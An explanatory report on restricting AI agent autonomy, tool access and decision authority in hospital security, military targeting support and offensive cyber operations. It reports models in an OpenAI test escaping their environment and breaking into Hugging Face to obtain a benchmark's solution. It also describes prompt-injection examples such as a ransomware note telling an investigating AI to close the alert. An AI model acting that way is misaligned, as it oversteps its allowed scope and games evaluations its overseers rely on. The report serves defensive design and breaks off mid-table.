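# Limiting AI autonomy and tool access in cyber defence and military decision support

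## AI in security work and what can be restricted

Computer security has used artificial intelligence for decades, mostly to flag unusual patterns for people to investigate. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have widened that role. A model with access to other programs can search a network's logs, look up a suspicious address and cut a computer off from the network. Armed forces use related systems to sort intelligence and suggest targets. Any organisation that installs such a system must decide what the system may read and change, and which decisions it may make without a person.

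An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools. A tool here is any software the model can operate, from a calculator to a firewall. A chatbot that explains what a piece of malware does is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when someone gives it a log search tool and asks it to find out whether that malware ran last night.

This report illustrates the restrictions with three recurring examples: an agent that defends a hospital, a tool that advises a military targeting staff, and an agent that disrupts an enemy's network.

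### The hospital's alert agent

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's networks, investigates alerts and responds to intrusions. These teams routinely receive more alerts than they can investigate. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, or about 3,000. These figures are second-hand, and the article puts false alarms at up to 99% in one passage and up to 80% in another, so its numbers are only a rough guide to scale. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) also describes overloaded analysts who often investigate only a limited number of alerts.

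Suppose an alert at 2 a.m. reports that a workstation on a ward has started rewriting files on a shared drive. The agent first reads data, querying the central log store for recent logins, programs running on the workstation and other machines it has contacted. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests agents on this stage. Each agent starts from a single alert, searches a live log store for evidence, and judges whether the alert warrants escalation.

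The hospital's agent can also conclude that the workstation probably has ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, and recommend isolating it. An analyst or the agent then decides whether to do so, and the agent sends the command. Microsoft's Defender security suite has an automatic version of this step, which blocks most of the device's network traffic for a limited time but keeps its link to the security services. Staff can release the machine once they finish investigating. None of this strictly needs a language model. Security teams already isolate machines through fixed playbooks, as Mohsin and colleagues point out, but those playbooks work poorly against attacks their writers did not foresee.

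If the agent is right, isolating the workstation stops the ransomware from spreading, but if it is wrong, the ward loses a working computer. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that scans of hospitals' internet-facing services detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 affected services examined, 239 dealt directly with patients, including imaging and fetal monitoring systems. The outage involved no AI agent, and wrongly isolating one workstation would be a far smaller event, but the damage came from defensive software that could stop many machines at once.

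### The targeting tool and the cyber agent

The military staff's tool is a decision-support system, software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. The staff's tool works in the second phase. An officer asks for possible targets in a district. The tool reads drone footage, intercepted messages and phone locations, looks for correlations among them, and returns a ranked list with a warehouse at the top. Officers check the entry, a commander approves the strike, and an aircrew carries it out.

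A decision-support tool analyses information and makes recommendations, but people decide and act. Blanchard and Bruun describe its risk as indirect because a person must believe a wrong output and act on it before anyone is harmed. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, so a false identification can lead directly to an attack. Human review of a decision-support tool can still be a weak safeguard. If the tool's description of a district omits the families living above a warehouse, the commander still makes the decision, but without knowing they are there. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens the safeguard further.

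The military cyber agent is a hypothetical example and does not describe any known system. A commander orders it to disrupt, for two hours, the network over which an enemy air-defence unit passes radar data. The agent maps the network, finds a server with an unpatched flaw, picks a route to the machine that relays the data, and shuts that machine down. A read-only version of this agent could do very little, because to learn anything about the enemy's network it would have to send traffic into it and often break into part of it, which the enemy may notice.

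The closest public case occurred during an OpenAI test, described in a July 2026 notice by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic-intelligence and cyber security agency. OpenAI gave several models a benchmark meant to measure their maximum cyber capability. The models got out of the test environment, in part by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, to obtain the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The models were not following a military order, but the case is relevant to a commander who assigns an agent to one network and expects it to stay there.

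| Stage | Hospital alert agent | Targeting tool | Military cyber agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Logs, logins, running programs | Footage, intercepts, phone locations | The enemy's network, which it must probe or enter |
| Recommending | Close, escalate or isolate | A ranked list of targets | A route and a method, which nobody may see |
| Deciding | Analyst or agent, depending on the settings | Commander | Commander picks the network, agent picks most steps |
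| Acting | Agent isolates the machine | Aircrew strikes | Agent disables the relay |
| Likely harm from an error | A ward loses a computer, or an intruder stays | An attack on the wrong people or building | Disruption of systems outside the target |

### Autonomy, tool access and decision authority

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person starting or approving each action. Tool access is the set of software, data, networks and credentials a model can use to read or change things. Decision authority is the right to make a decision rather than advise the person who makes it. An organisation can set each one separately.

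Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a choice developers make. They grade it by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They distinguish autonomy from tool access by imagining an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised, which makes it highly autonomous despite its limited tools. Another agent might have a browser, a code editor and a file system but little autonomy, because it stops to ask its user at every turn.

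Some scales do not separate autonomy from tool access. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a five-level spectrum of autonomy with "tool-assisted" as the middle level, below systems that plan and act with little oversight. A calculator that runs unsupervised has no obvious place on this spectrum. This is a practical problem for anyone writing restrictions, because a single level does not show whether a system lacks a tool or only needs permission to use it.

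*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adds a second scale for reach, meaning what a system can access and change. It runs from a model that only reasons over text it receives, through read-only access to outside sources, up to changes that are hard to undo. Two of the paper's examples combine autonomy and reach in opposite ways. One agent scans new legislation continuously but cannot alter official records, while a supervisor reads its output and watches for exceptions. The other can update such records but acts only when an operator triggers each step. The hospital could build either kind. For example, it could let an agent read every log in the building all night but only write notes for the morning shift. It could also give an agent only the isolation command and let it use that command freely on office laptops.

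The same tool can operate with different levels of autonomy. In Defender, administrators choose for each group of devices whether remediation runs automatically or only after approval. The setting names can mislead, however, because according to Microsoft's configuration guide, automatic attack disruption, which isolates machines during an attack, still works without manual approval under the "semi" automation setting.

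Decision authority is the easiest of these to overlook, because a model can hold it without being able to change a machine. If a triage agent can only read logs and mark alerts as harmless, but nobody looks at those alerts again, its decision is final and any intruder it missed stays in the network. Safin and Balta consider the read-only monitor acceptable even under strict compliance rules because it cannot alter any system of record. That argument addresses harm from the agent's actions but leaves out harm from intrusions it marks as harmless, which in a hospital could easily be worse than one mistaken isolation. The targeting tool, by contrast, may run around the clock over enormous quantities of data and still have no authority to decide anything.

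*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an assessment of what an agent can do informs, but does not determine, how much autonomy it receives. In practice, however, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

An agent's autonomy and reach are separate settings, but their risks are connected. Safin and Balta argue that as autonomy rises people have fewer chances to correct errors, so the agent's reach must shrink to what the model can handle reliably alone. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is stricter and recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that advice would keep the hospital's agent away from clinical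 machines and rule out the military cyber agent altogether. The Directorate's July notice is less strict, advising organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand autonomy and privileges as their confidence and assurance measures mature.

### What a restriction costs

Operational usefulness is what the system adds to the mission, measured by tasks completed, time saved, errors avoided and staff time needed. The hospital could collect all of this from its own records:

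- the share of alerts that someone or something investigated to a conclusion
- the minutes from alert to response
- the number of isolated machines that turned out to be clean
- the staff minutes per case

The count of staff minutes has to include the time people spend checking the agent's work. If the agent saves an analyst twelve minutes of searching but its report takes nine minutes to verify, the net gain is three minutes.

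Mistaken automated actions need the most care. Microsoft claims a confidence level of 99% or higher for Defender's containment actions, by which it means that at least 99 of every 100 detections are genuine (the detectors' precision). The figure comes from Microsoft's own production data. At that rate, a hospital with 300 containments a year should expect up to three mistaken ones. The percentage doesn't show how many attacks the detectors missed, or whether a mistaken containment affected a laptop in the accounts office or a workstation beside an operating theatre.

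Effects are harder to measure in the military examples. A targeting staff can time its own work, but it learns of a wrongful strike only if someone investigates afterwards. The cyber agent's commander may see that the radar data stopped for two hours but not what else stopped with it.

Tighter limits prevent some errors and some misuse, but they also slow the response, reduce coverage and occasionally prevent the task from being done. If a hospital requires approval before isolating any device, ransomware keeps encrypting files until someone approves the isolation. Microsoft lets customers exclude particular devices from automatic containment but advises against it, because exclusions can weaken protection against serious attacks. A hospital might still reasonably exclude its operating theatre workstations, accepting more exposure to intruders there in return for fewer mistaken shutdowns.

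Some restrictions don't hinder the task because they remove only permissions it never uses. This is the basis of least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. Safin and Balta similarly define reach relative to the task, so a redundant tool adds nothing meaningful. But a permission the task doesn't need can be very useful to someone with a different purpose. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. It could have applied the patch just as well without write access to those logs.

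It is hard to tell which permissions an agent does not need. A credential for restoring backups might go unused for eleven months and then become the most important one the agent has. Usage records alone cannot distinguish it from a credential the agent no longer needs, so someone has to use a description of the task, including possible emergencies, to decide which permissions to keep.

### Weapons-level regulation

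An organisation chooses all of these limits for itself. States set weapons-level regulation, which consists of rules for weapons or military goods. It includes weapons reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to carry out these reviews. Weapons-level regulation also includes rules on autonomous weapons, which states debate chiefly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and export controls, which restrict the transfer of military and other sensitive technology abroad. How far these rules apply to the targeting tool or the cyber agent depends partly on what the law counts as a "weapon".

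Whether a system is decision support or an autonomous weapon can also depend on its settings. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. Switching modes can turn decision support into an autonomous weapon without any change to the missiles or radar. Blanchard and Bruun use the Patriot to argue that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine a system's function.

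## Deciding which actions the system may take alone

The hospital's agent can search a log, close an alert, lock a doctor's account or cut a server off the network. A single autonomy setting would either slow down the harmless actions or leave the dangerous ones unchecked, so the hospital has to decide for each action whether the agent may take it alone.

It starts by listing every action the agent could take. The list should come from the permissions the agent holds, because a task description can miss things. An account that can isolate a machine may also be able to delete files from it, even if nobody ever meant the agent to do that. Staff then rate each action on four points:

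- **Reversibility:** whether staff can undo the action before the harm spreads
- **Reach:** how many machines, people or records one use can affect
- **Cost of error:** what happens if the agent acts on a false alarm
- **Cost of delay:** what happens if the agent is right but has to wait

The ratings lead to one of four levels:

- **Read only:** the agent looks things up and changes nothing.
- **Recommend:** the agent proposes the action and a person carries it out.
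- **Act after approval:** the agent carries out the action once a person agrees.
- **Act and report:** the agent acts, then tells a person who can undo it.

A person decides in both "recommend" and "act after approval", but only the second requires the agent to hold a credential for the action. Letting the agent act after approval saves staff the work of carrying out the command. But an agent that only recommends doesn't need the credential, so an attacker who takes control of it can't use it to switch off a server.

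The hospital's table might look like this, with illustrative ratings:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Reach | Cost of error | Cost of delay | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search login records | Nothing to undo, but a search can expose private data | Every record the agent can open | Low | Slower investigation | Read only |
| Close an alert as harmless | Yes, if anyone looks at it again | One alert | An intruder stays | A longer queue | Act and report, with staff rechecking a sample |
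| Isolate an office laptop | Within minutes | One user | Some lost work | Ransomware spreads | Act and report |
| Lock a doctor's account | Within minutes | One person, on every system | The doctor can't open records mid-shift | An intruder keeps using the account | Act after approval |
| Isolate a server that runs patient devices | Quickly on the network, more slowly on the wards | Several wards | Possible harm to patients | Ransomware spreads | Act after approval |
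| Wipe and rebuild a machine | Only from a backup | One machine | Lost data and evidence | Small, once the machine is isolated | Recommend |

It often helps to split a response into a quick step that staff can reverse and a permanent step that they can take their time over. For example, isolating an infected machine stops the spread, so wiping it can wait.

The right limit differs between the military examples. Nobody can undo a strike, so the targeting tool should go no further than "recommend". The cyber agent can do very little at "read only", so its commander would have to rate each probe of the enemy's network as an action. Restarting the relay might be easy, but if the enemy notices the intrusion, the commander can't undo that.

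### The Security Autonomy Matrix

The Security Autonomy Matrix from SANS, a security training company, is a practitioner's version of this procedure. It is a table with one row for each security workflow in which the AI's mistakes could be harmful or hard to reverse. The matrix sorts actions into five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each class its own level of autonomy. For example, an agent that cleans up phishing emails could read every mailbox on its own but need a person's approval for each deletion.

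The matrix has five levels. "Manual" does not involve the AI, "advisory" matches "recommend" above, and "supervised" matches "act after approval". The other two are forms of "act and report". At "conditional", the agent acts alone within set limits and a person handles exceptions. At "independent", a person only audits the agent's actions afterwards.

Each row also names an accountable person, who decides whether to widen, renew or withdraw the agent's autonomy. Someone else may approve individual actions. In the matrix's sample row for isolating machines, which uses invented values, the accountable person is the manager of the security operations centre. An analyst approves each isolation, and a more senior incident lead must approve isolating any server or any group of more than five workstations.

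The row also lists what reopens the decision. Two false isolations in a quarter keep the agent at "supervised", or return it to that level. Accurate isolations throughout a quarter are grounds for letting it act alone on high-confidence detections, up to five workstations per incident. A significant change to the underlying model also reopens the decision, because the agent's record was based on the old model. Every grant of autonomy has an expiry date, and if nobody renews it, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

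A quarter without mistakes can be weak evidence that the agent is reliable, though. If the agent isolates ten machines in a quarter and has a 10% chance of being wrong each time, it still has about a 35% chance of making no mistakes and qualifying for more autonomy. A small hospital would need to wait longer, or test the agent on old alerts whose correct answers the hospital already knows.

The matrix also gives little weight to delay. SANS advises weighing how much damage a mistake could do against how quickly staff can reverse it. Neither measure includes the damage an intruder does while the agent waits for an answer.

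### A rule for weighing delay against error

A simple calculation can include that damage. It needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the alert is real
- d, the damage a real attack does per minute
- t, the number of minutes that approval adds
- F, the cost of acting on a false alarm
- q, the share of false alarms that the approver catches

If the agent acts alone, it stops a real attack immediately but pays F for every false alarm. False alarms make up 1 − p of the alerts, so the expected cost per alert is:

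(1 − p) · F

If the agent waits, a real attack does d · t of extra damage. The approver stops some of the false alarms but lets through a share of 1 − q. The expected cost per alert is now:

p · d · t + (1 − p) · (1 − q) · F

Acting alone is better when the first cost is lower than the second, which simplifies to:

**p · d · t > (1 − p) · q · F**

The left side is the expected damage from waiting. The right side is what the approver saves by catching false alarms.

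In an illustrative case, the hospital's agent finds signs of ransomware. The alert has a 90% chance of being real, the attack does $2,000 of damage a minute, approval takes 20 minutes, and the approver catches half of the false alarms. Waiting for approval costs an average of 0.9 × $2,000 × 20, or $36,000, per alert. The approver prevents a mistake in 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, of alerts. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if F, the cost of a mistaken action, is more than $36,000 ÷ 0.05, or $720,000.

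The agent should isolate a suspect office laptop at once, because a mistake might cost a few hundred dollars in lost work. Wrongly cutting off a server that runs patient devices could lead to cancelled operations and diverted ambulances. If the hospital estimates that cost at $2 million, the agent should wait for a person to approve the action.

The result for the server assumes that d stays at $2,000, but ransomware on an important server may also do more damage per minute. At $10,000 a minute, the break-even cost rises to $3.6 million, and the agent should isolate the server without asking. A server's importance alone therefore can't determine whether the agent should ask first, because it raises both the cost of a mistake and the cost of waiting.

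The break-even value of F also moves a great deal with the approver's speed and accuracy:

| Minutes approval adds (t) | Approver catches 10% (q = 0.1) | Approver catches 50% (q = 0.5) | Approver catches 90% (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $360,000 | $72,000 | $40,000 |
| 20 | $3.6 million | $720,000 | $400,000 |
| 60 | $10.8 million | $2.16 million | $1.2 million |

A fast, careful approver makes approval worthwhile for many more actions. With a careless one, the rule favours letting the agent act alone even on the $2 million server, because approval is then nearly worthless, not because the agent is any better. The hospital would do better to fix the approval step than to remove it. The value of q is hard to guess, since automation bias can lead approvers to approve alerts without checking them properly.

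The result is even more sensitive to p. If the alert has only a 50% chance of being real, the break-even cost falls from $720,000 to $80,000. At 99%, the figure Microsoft claims for Defender's containment actions, it rises to $7.92 million. A hospital that copies a vendor's confidence figure into the formula could justify almost any automatic action, so it should estimate p from its own alerts.

### What the rule leaves out

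The rule measures everything in dollars, including harm to patients. A hospital may reasonably refuse to do that and instead require a person's approval for any action that could interrupt care. But ransomware can interrupt care too, so waiting for approval can also harm patients. The hospital would need someone awake and able to answer quickly.

It also treats each alert separately. If a faulty update makes the detector wrongly flag 200 laptops at once, isolating them all does much more than 200 times the harm of isolating one, because staff have no spare machines to move to. The CrowdStrike outage also began with one faulty update. A cap on how many machines the agent may isolate alone, like the limit of five in the sample row, is a sensible protection against this kind of failure.

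An attacker can also change p. Someone who learns what triggers an isolation could imitate it to make the hospital's own agent take chosen machines offline. Last year's false alarm rate doesn't reflect this risk. The cap limits the damage, but an attacker could use it up with five false alarms, and the agent would then need approval to respond to the real attack.

The formula also assumes that the approver never rejects a real alert, which makes the approval step look better than it is, and that damage grows by the same amount every minute. In a real intrusion, the damage can jump when the intruder reaches a second machine, so it matters how long that takes.

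### How fast intruders move

Security companies call the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another "breakout time". CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest gives an average of 34 minutes and a fastest case of four minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*. Both companies sell faster defences and mostly measure their own cases.

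On these figures, a 20-minute approval step would use most of the time available in an average case. That time starts when the intruder gets in, but the alert may come some minutes later. In the fastest cases, no approver could respond in time.

*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) relays CrowdStrike's account of a more recent case, in which an attacker used an AI agent inside an Argentine healthcare organisation. After security controls blocked its first attempt, the agent switched tactics within 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five credential hashes (scrambled passwords) from the server that manages logins. The attacker compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. CrowdStrike could see the agents at work because the attackers had left their tools exposed online, so more careful attackers may behave differently.

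A fast response matters more for some intrusions than for others. Mandiant, also a vendor, found that when one group of intruders passes access to another, the median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) also reports that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of investigations. The median time before victims discovered an intrusion rose from 11 days to 14, and for espionage it was 122 days. If a spy has been in the network for four months, another 20 minutes will rarely matter. The hospital should therefore set d separately for each kind of alert, with a much higher value for ransomware than for a suspicious login from months ago.

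ReliaQuest also claims that defenders using AI agents contain an attack in four minutes on average, against 16 hours for manual response. That comparison doesn't measure the delay that approval adds, because people responding manually also investigate the attack, whereas an approver only checks a recommendation the agent has prepared. The delay from approval alone could be far shorter than 16 hours.

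### The AI Cyber Challenge

Acting quickly is only useful if the system does the job well. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this on a large scale in a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that searched real open-source software for security flaws and wrote patches for them. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help.

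The organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams' systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives lower rates of 77% and 61%, because DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63.

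The presentation shows that DARPA's widely quoted cost of $152 per task is the cost per success, not per patch. A success could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, a correct verdict on a bug report, or a bundle linking such findings.

The systems also differed widely, which the combined results don't show. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the teams' code and the contest's records. For most teams, more than 75% of submitted patches were accurate, but for two teams the figures were 31.7% and 23.3%. Differences in stability explained most of the gap in scores. One system probably ran out of memory on its main scheduling machine and then stopped working. Not all the flaws were hard to find. In a separate experiment, the researchers found 34 of the 63 with fuzzing alone, a standard technique that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks.

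The contest also penalized errors lightly. A system that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost only about 6% of its points for that challenge. F in the decision rule was therefore tiny, so it made sense for the systems to submit without asking anyone. F would be much larger for a hospital that installed a bad patch on a live server.

The results are good evidence for letting an agent find flaws and draft patches alone, since a bad draft wastes only a reviewer's time, but not for letting it install those patches. The contest had no comparison group in which people approved the patches, so it can't show how an approval step would have affected speed or accuracy.

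An official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the contest, told reporters that healthcare takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days elsewhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. An agent that writes a patch in 45 minutes could shorten this delay, but the hospital still has to test and install the patch before it is protected.

### Why offensive agents have more freedom

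Researchers have given offensive agents more freedom than defensive ones. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems from the research literature. All of the offensive systems could execute actions autonomously, as could 85.7% of the defensive ones.

That gap widens when the count excludes "copilots", which only assist a human operator. The figures then fall to 44 of 47 offensive systems (94%) and 15 of 35 defensive systems (43%). The gap is wider still for systems that work from start to finish with little or no human involvement, which make up 83.0% of the offensive group and 14.3% of the defensive group.

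Defenders may be holding back out of prudence. Shahriar and colleagues call the restraint a deliberate trade-off and point out that quarantining a machine can seriously disrupt an organisation. Elsewhere in the survey, they attribute the gap to differences in technical capability as well as in acceptable risk, and they cite a test in which leading models failed badly at finding malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. If an agent can't reliably tell an attack from normal activity, p is low, and asking a person first makes sense.

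The decision rule suggests a simpler explanation, which is that attackers lose little when their agents break something. Offensive research agents often work in isolated test environments, where breaking something does little harm, and real criminals don't bear the losses when they crash a hospital server. With F close to zero, an attacker following the rule would let the agent act alone almost every time. Defenders own the systems they might break, so they would give their agents less freedom even if they made every decision well. The military cyber agent falls between the two, because its commander answers for any disruption outside the target.

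Limiting an agent's autonomy may instead handicap defenders, since attackers don't wait for approval. This is most plausible for incident response, where a delay of minutes can matter. The survey found less defensive research on incident response than on any other area, with six papers compared with 27 on detection. But it didn't measure whether defenders with more autonomous agents lose less to intruders, and it covered research systems, which may differ from what organisations use.

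The survey also graded each system as a whole, so an agent that isolates laptops on its own but asks before touching a server could fall into the same category as one that asks before isolating anything. The first arrangement is sensible, but the second probably does the hospital more harm than good. The survey's percentages can't show how many defenders use each.

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), of the Spanish company Alias Robotics, argue in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* that defenders must accept "some degree of unrestricted exploration" by AI agents. They argue that overly cautious systems would leave defenders unable to use AI fully against increasingly sophisticated threats. In October 2025 they entered their own agent, CAI, in a 48-hour industrial control systems contest run by the security company Dragos. They report that CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges and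 briefly held first place among more than 1,000 teams. It finished sixth after they paused it at the halfway point.

CAI reached 10,000 points at a rate 37% higher than the average of the top five human teams, but that average includes one very slow starter, and CAI was only about 3% faster than the quickest human team. It also wasn't fully autonomous, because people fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave it minimal hints. More importantly, every challenge had a definite goal, and a wrong answer couldn't shut down a factory. The contest shows that an agent can analyse evidence quickly, but it gives no information about F, which determines whether the agent should act alone on its analysis.

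Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose a graduated scheme that would let agents analyse logs and triage alerts alone but require human authorisation to isolate a system or hunt for threats in a live industrial network. The scheme is stricter about isolation than the hospital's table, which makes sense because stopping the wrong machine in a factory or power station can be dangerous.

Their scheme is looser on triage, which they count as low-risk. This is harder to accept, because a user will soon call the help desk if the agent wrongly isolates their machine, but nobody calls about an alert that the agent wrongly closed.

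## Limiting tools and permissions, and measuring the cost

The hospital has decided that its agent may not wipe a machine or cut off a server by itself. Enforcing this rule in software outside the model is safer than putting it in the agent's instructions, because the command then fails even if the model tries to send it. Models sometimes misread or ignore instructions, and an attacker may be able to get a model to break them.

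### Controls outside the model

Least privilege requires several controls. Each limits a different failure but can also stop the agent from doing something useful.

| Control | Failure it limits | Task it can break |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | One stolen login opens every system, and logs don't show which agent acted | An investigation stalls when one agent hands it to another with less access |
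| Narrow credentials that expire | An intruder uses a stolen key months later or on other systems | A long investigation loses access halfway through |
| Read-only tools | The agent changes or deletes something by mistake | Containing an attack without waiting for a person |
| A list of allowed network destinations | The agent sends data to an attacker or downloads malware | Looking up a suspicious address on a site that isn't listed |
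| An isolated environment | Malware that the agent opens spreads to other systems | Comparing the malware with activity on live machines |
| A policy check on each tool call | The agent misuses a permission it legitimately holds | An urgent action that the policy's writers didn't foresee |

A policy check is an ordinary program that sits between the model and its tools. When the model sends a request to isolate a machine, the program looks the machine up and, if it runs patient devices, holds the request until a person approves it. The program can also stop the model after, say, five isolations. This works only if the model has no other way to run the isolation command.

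The check also has to run every time. In their joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which include the US agencies CISA and the NSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated one. Their example is a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and then changes contracts and approves payments, which look normal in the logs because a trusted agent made them.

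The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and rejecting any agent not on a central register. They also advise against letting agents change their own privileges or write to logs. In summary, CISA (2026) advises on autonomy that agents never be given broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. New Business carries similar advice to give agents the minimum access for the shortest time, with temporary credentials where possible.

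Restricting what a model can read also limits what it can find. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) describes an invented scenario in which a model searches an organisation's network for ways an attacker could get in. The model links a harmless-looking configuration error, an account with too many permissions and a minor software flaw into one workable attack. It has "relatively broad permissions", and would probably miss the connection if it could see only one of the three systems. A hospital could allow such a search for a few days, with read-only access and no connection to the internet.

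The same document advises limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". That would permit isolating one office laptop but not wiping it. However, it also calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", and isolating a laptop changes its state. The two recommendations are consistent only if approving a category of action in advance counts as human approval.

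The military cyber agent needs the same controls, but they are harder to apply. Its commander could route all its traffic through a gateway that allows connections only to the enemy unit's addresses. This would keep the agent out of a neighbouring hospital's network, but it might also end the mission if the only path to the radar relay ran through a machine outside those addresses.

### Prompt injection

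Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in data a model will read. For example, a web page might contain a sentence telling any AI that reads it to forward the user's emails. The attack can work because a language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and it can confuse the two.

A security agent is unusually exposed to attack because its work requires reading material from attackers. It opens phishing emails and malware, and even an ordinary log can contain text an intruder chose, such as a file name or username. The joint guidance mentions phishing emails that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

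Suppose the ransomware on the hospital's workstation leaves behind a text file. In it, the attacker poses as the IT department and writes that the machine is part of a drill and that any AI investigating it should close the alert. Limiting the agent to read-only access to the workstation wouldn't prevent the harm, because the attacker only wants the agent to reach the wrong conclusion.

Developers can train models to ignore such instructions or add a filter that looks for them. These defences stop some attacks but can't guarantee to stop them all. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers defeated a combination of two such defences every time and got past 12 others with similar ease. The paper favours a defence that doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

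### Information-flow control

Information-flow control keeps track of where data came from and uses that to decide what an agent may do with it. In the hospital, it would work like this:

1. **Software outside the model labels the data.** An analyst's request gets the label "trusted", and the suspicious text file gets "untrusted". A separate label lists the people who may read each item.
2. **The labels follow the data.** If the model writes a summary using both the request and the file, the summary is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one source and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.
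3. **A policy check compares the labels with the proposed action.** An action with real consequences, such as closing an alert, can go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. The agent may also send data out if every recipient has permission to read it.
4. **The system blocks an action that fails the check, or asks a person.** The text file can still fool the model, but the model can't close the alert on the strength of it.

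A simple version of this quickly becomes unworkable. Once the model has read one untrusted file, everything it does afterwards is treated as untrusted, and it needs a person's approval for every consequential action. Some systems therefore hide untrusted content from the model that plans the work. The planner receives only a placeholder, such as "contents of file 3", which it can pass to a second model that has no tools. The second model reads the file and answers a narrow question about it, and some designs let the planner receive the answer if it comes from a fixed list.

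This suits a task like "save every attachment from this morning", where the planner doesn't need the attachments' contents. Investigating an alert is harder because the verdict depends on the content. The hospital could ask the second model for a yes or no on whether a file is a ransom note. An attacker might still cause a wrong answer but couldn't use that answer to insert a new command.

Labelling takes judgement as well. A login time recorded by the hospital's own server deserves more trust than the username an intruder typed. But an intruder who controls a machine may be able to forge every record it produces. Almost everything the military cyber agent reads comes from the enemy's network, so strict labelling would send nearly every step back to the commander.

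### What task completion leaves out

In earlier studies, agents with information-flow control completed up to 30% fewer tasks on a standard test than agents without it. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that the comparison was unfair. The protected agent could act only when its actions passed the policy checks, while the unprotected agent could do anything. In practice, someone using an unprotected agent for serious work would have to approve its risky actions.

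They propose two measures of this human work. The first is the total number of approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes within a given limit on approvals. This share shows what the agent can do alone when the limit is zero, and equals the usual completion rate when there is no limit.

The researchers tested four agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. "Basic" asks for approval before every consequential action. "Basic-IFC" adds information-flow control and asks for approval only when an action fails the policy check. FIDES also hides untrusted data from the planner. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but gives the planner the policies so that it can look for a plan that complies with them.

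Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. This saves time, but if the email is malicious, one careless approval allows all ten actions.

The table gives averages over five repetitions for two of the underlying models:

| Model | Agent | Tasks completed, unlimited approvals | Tasks completed, no approvals | Total approvals needed |
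|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Basic | 62.5% | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | Basic-IFC | 62.5% | 35.5% | 32.4 |
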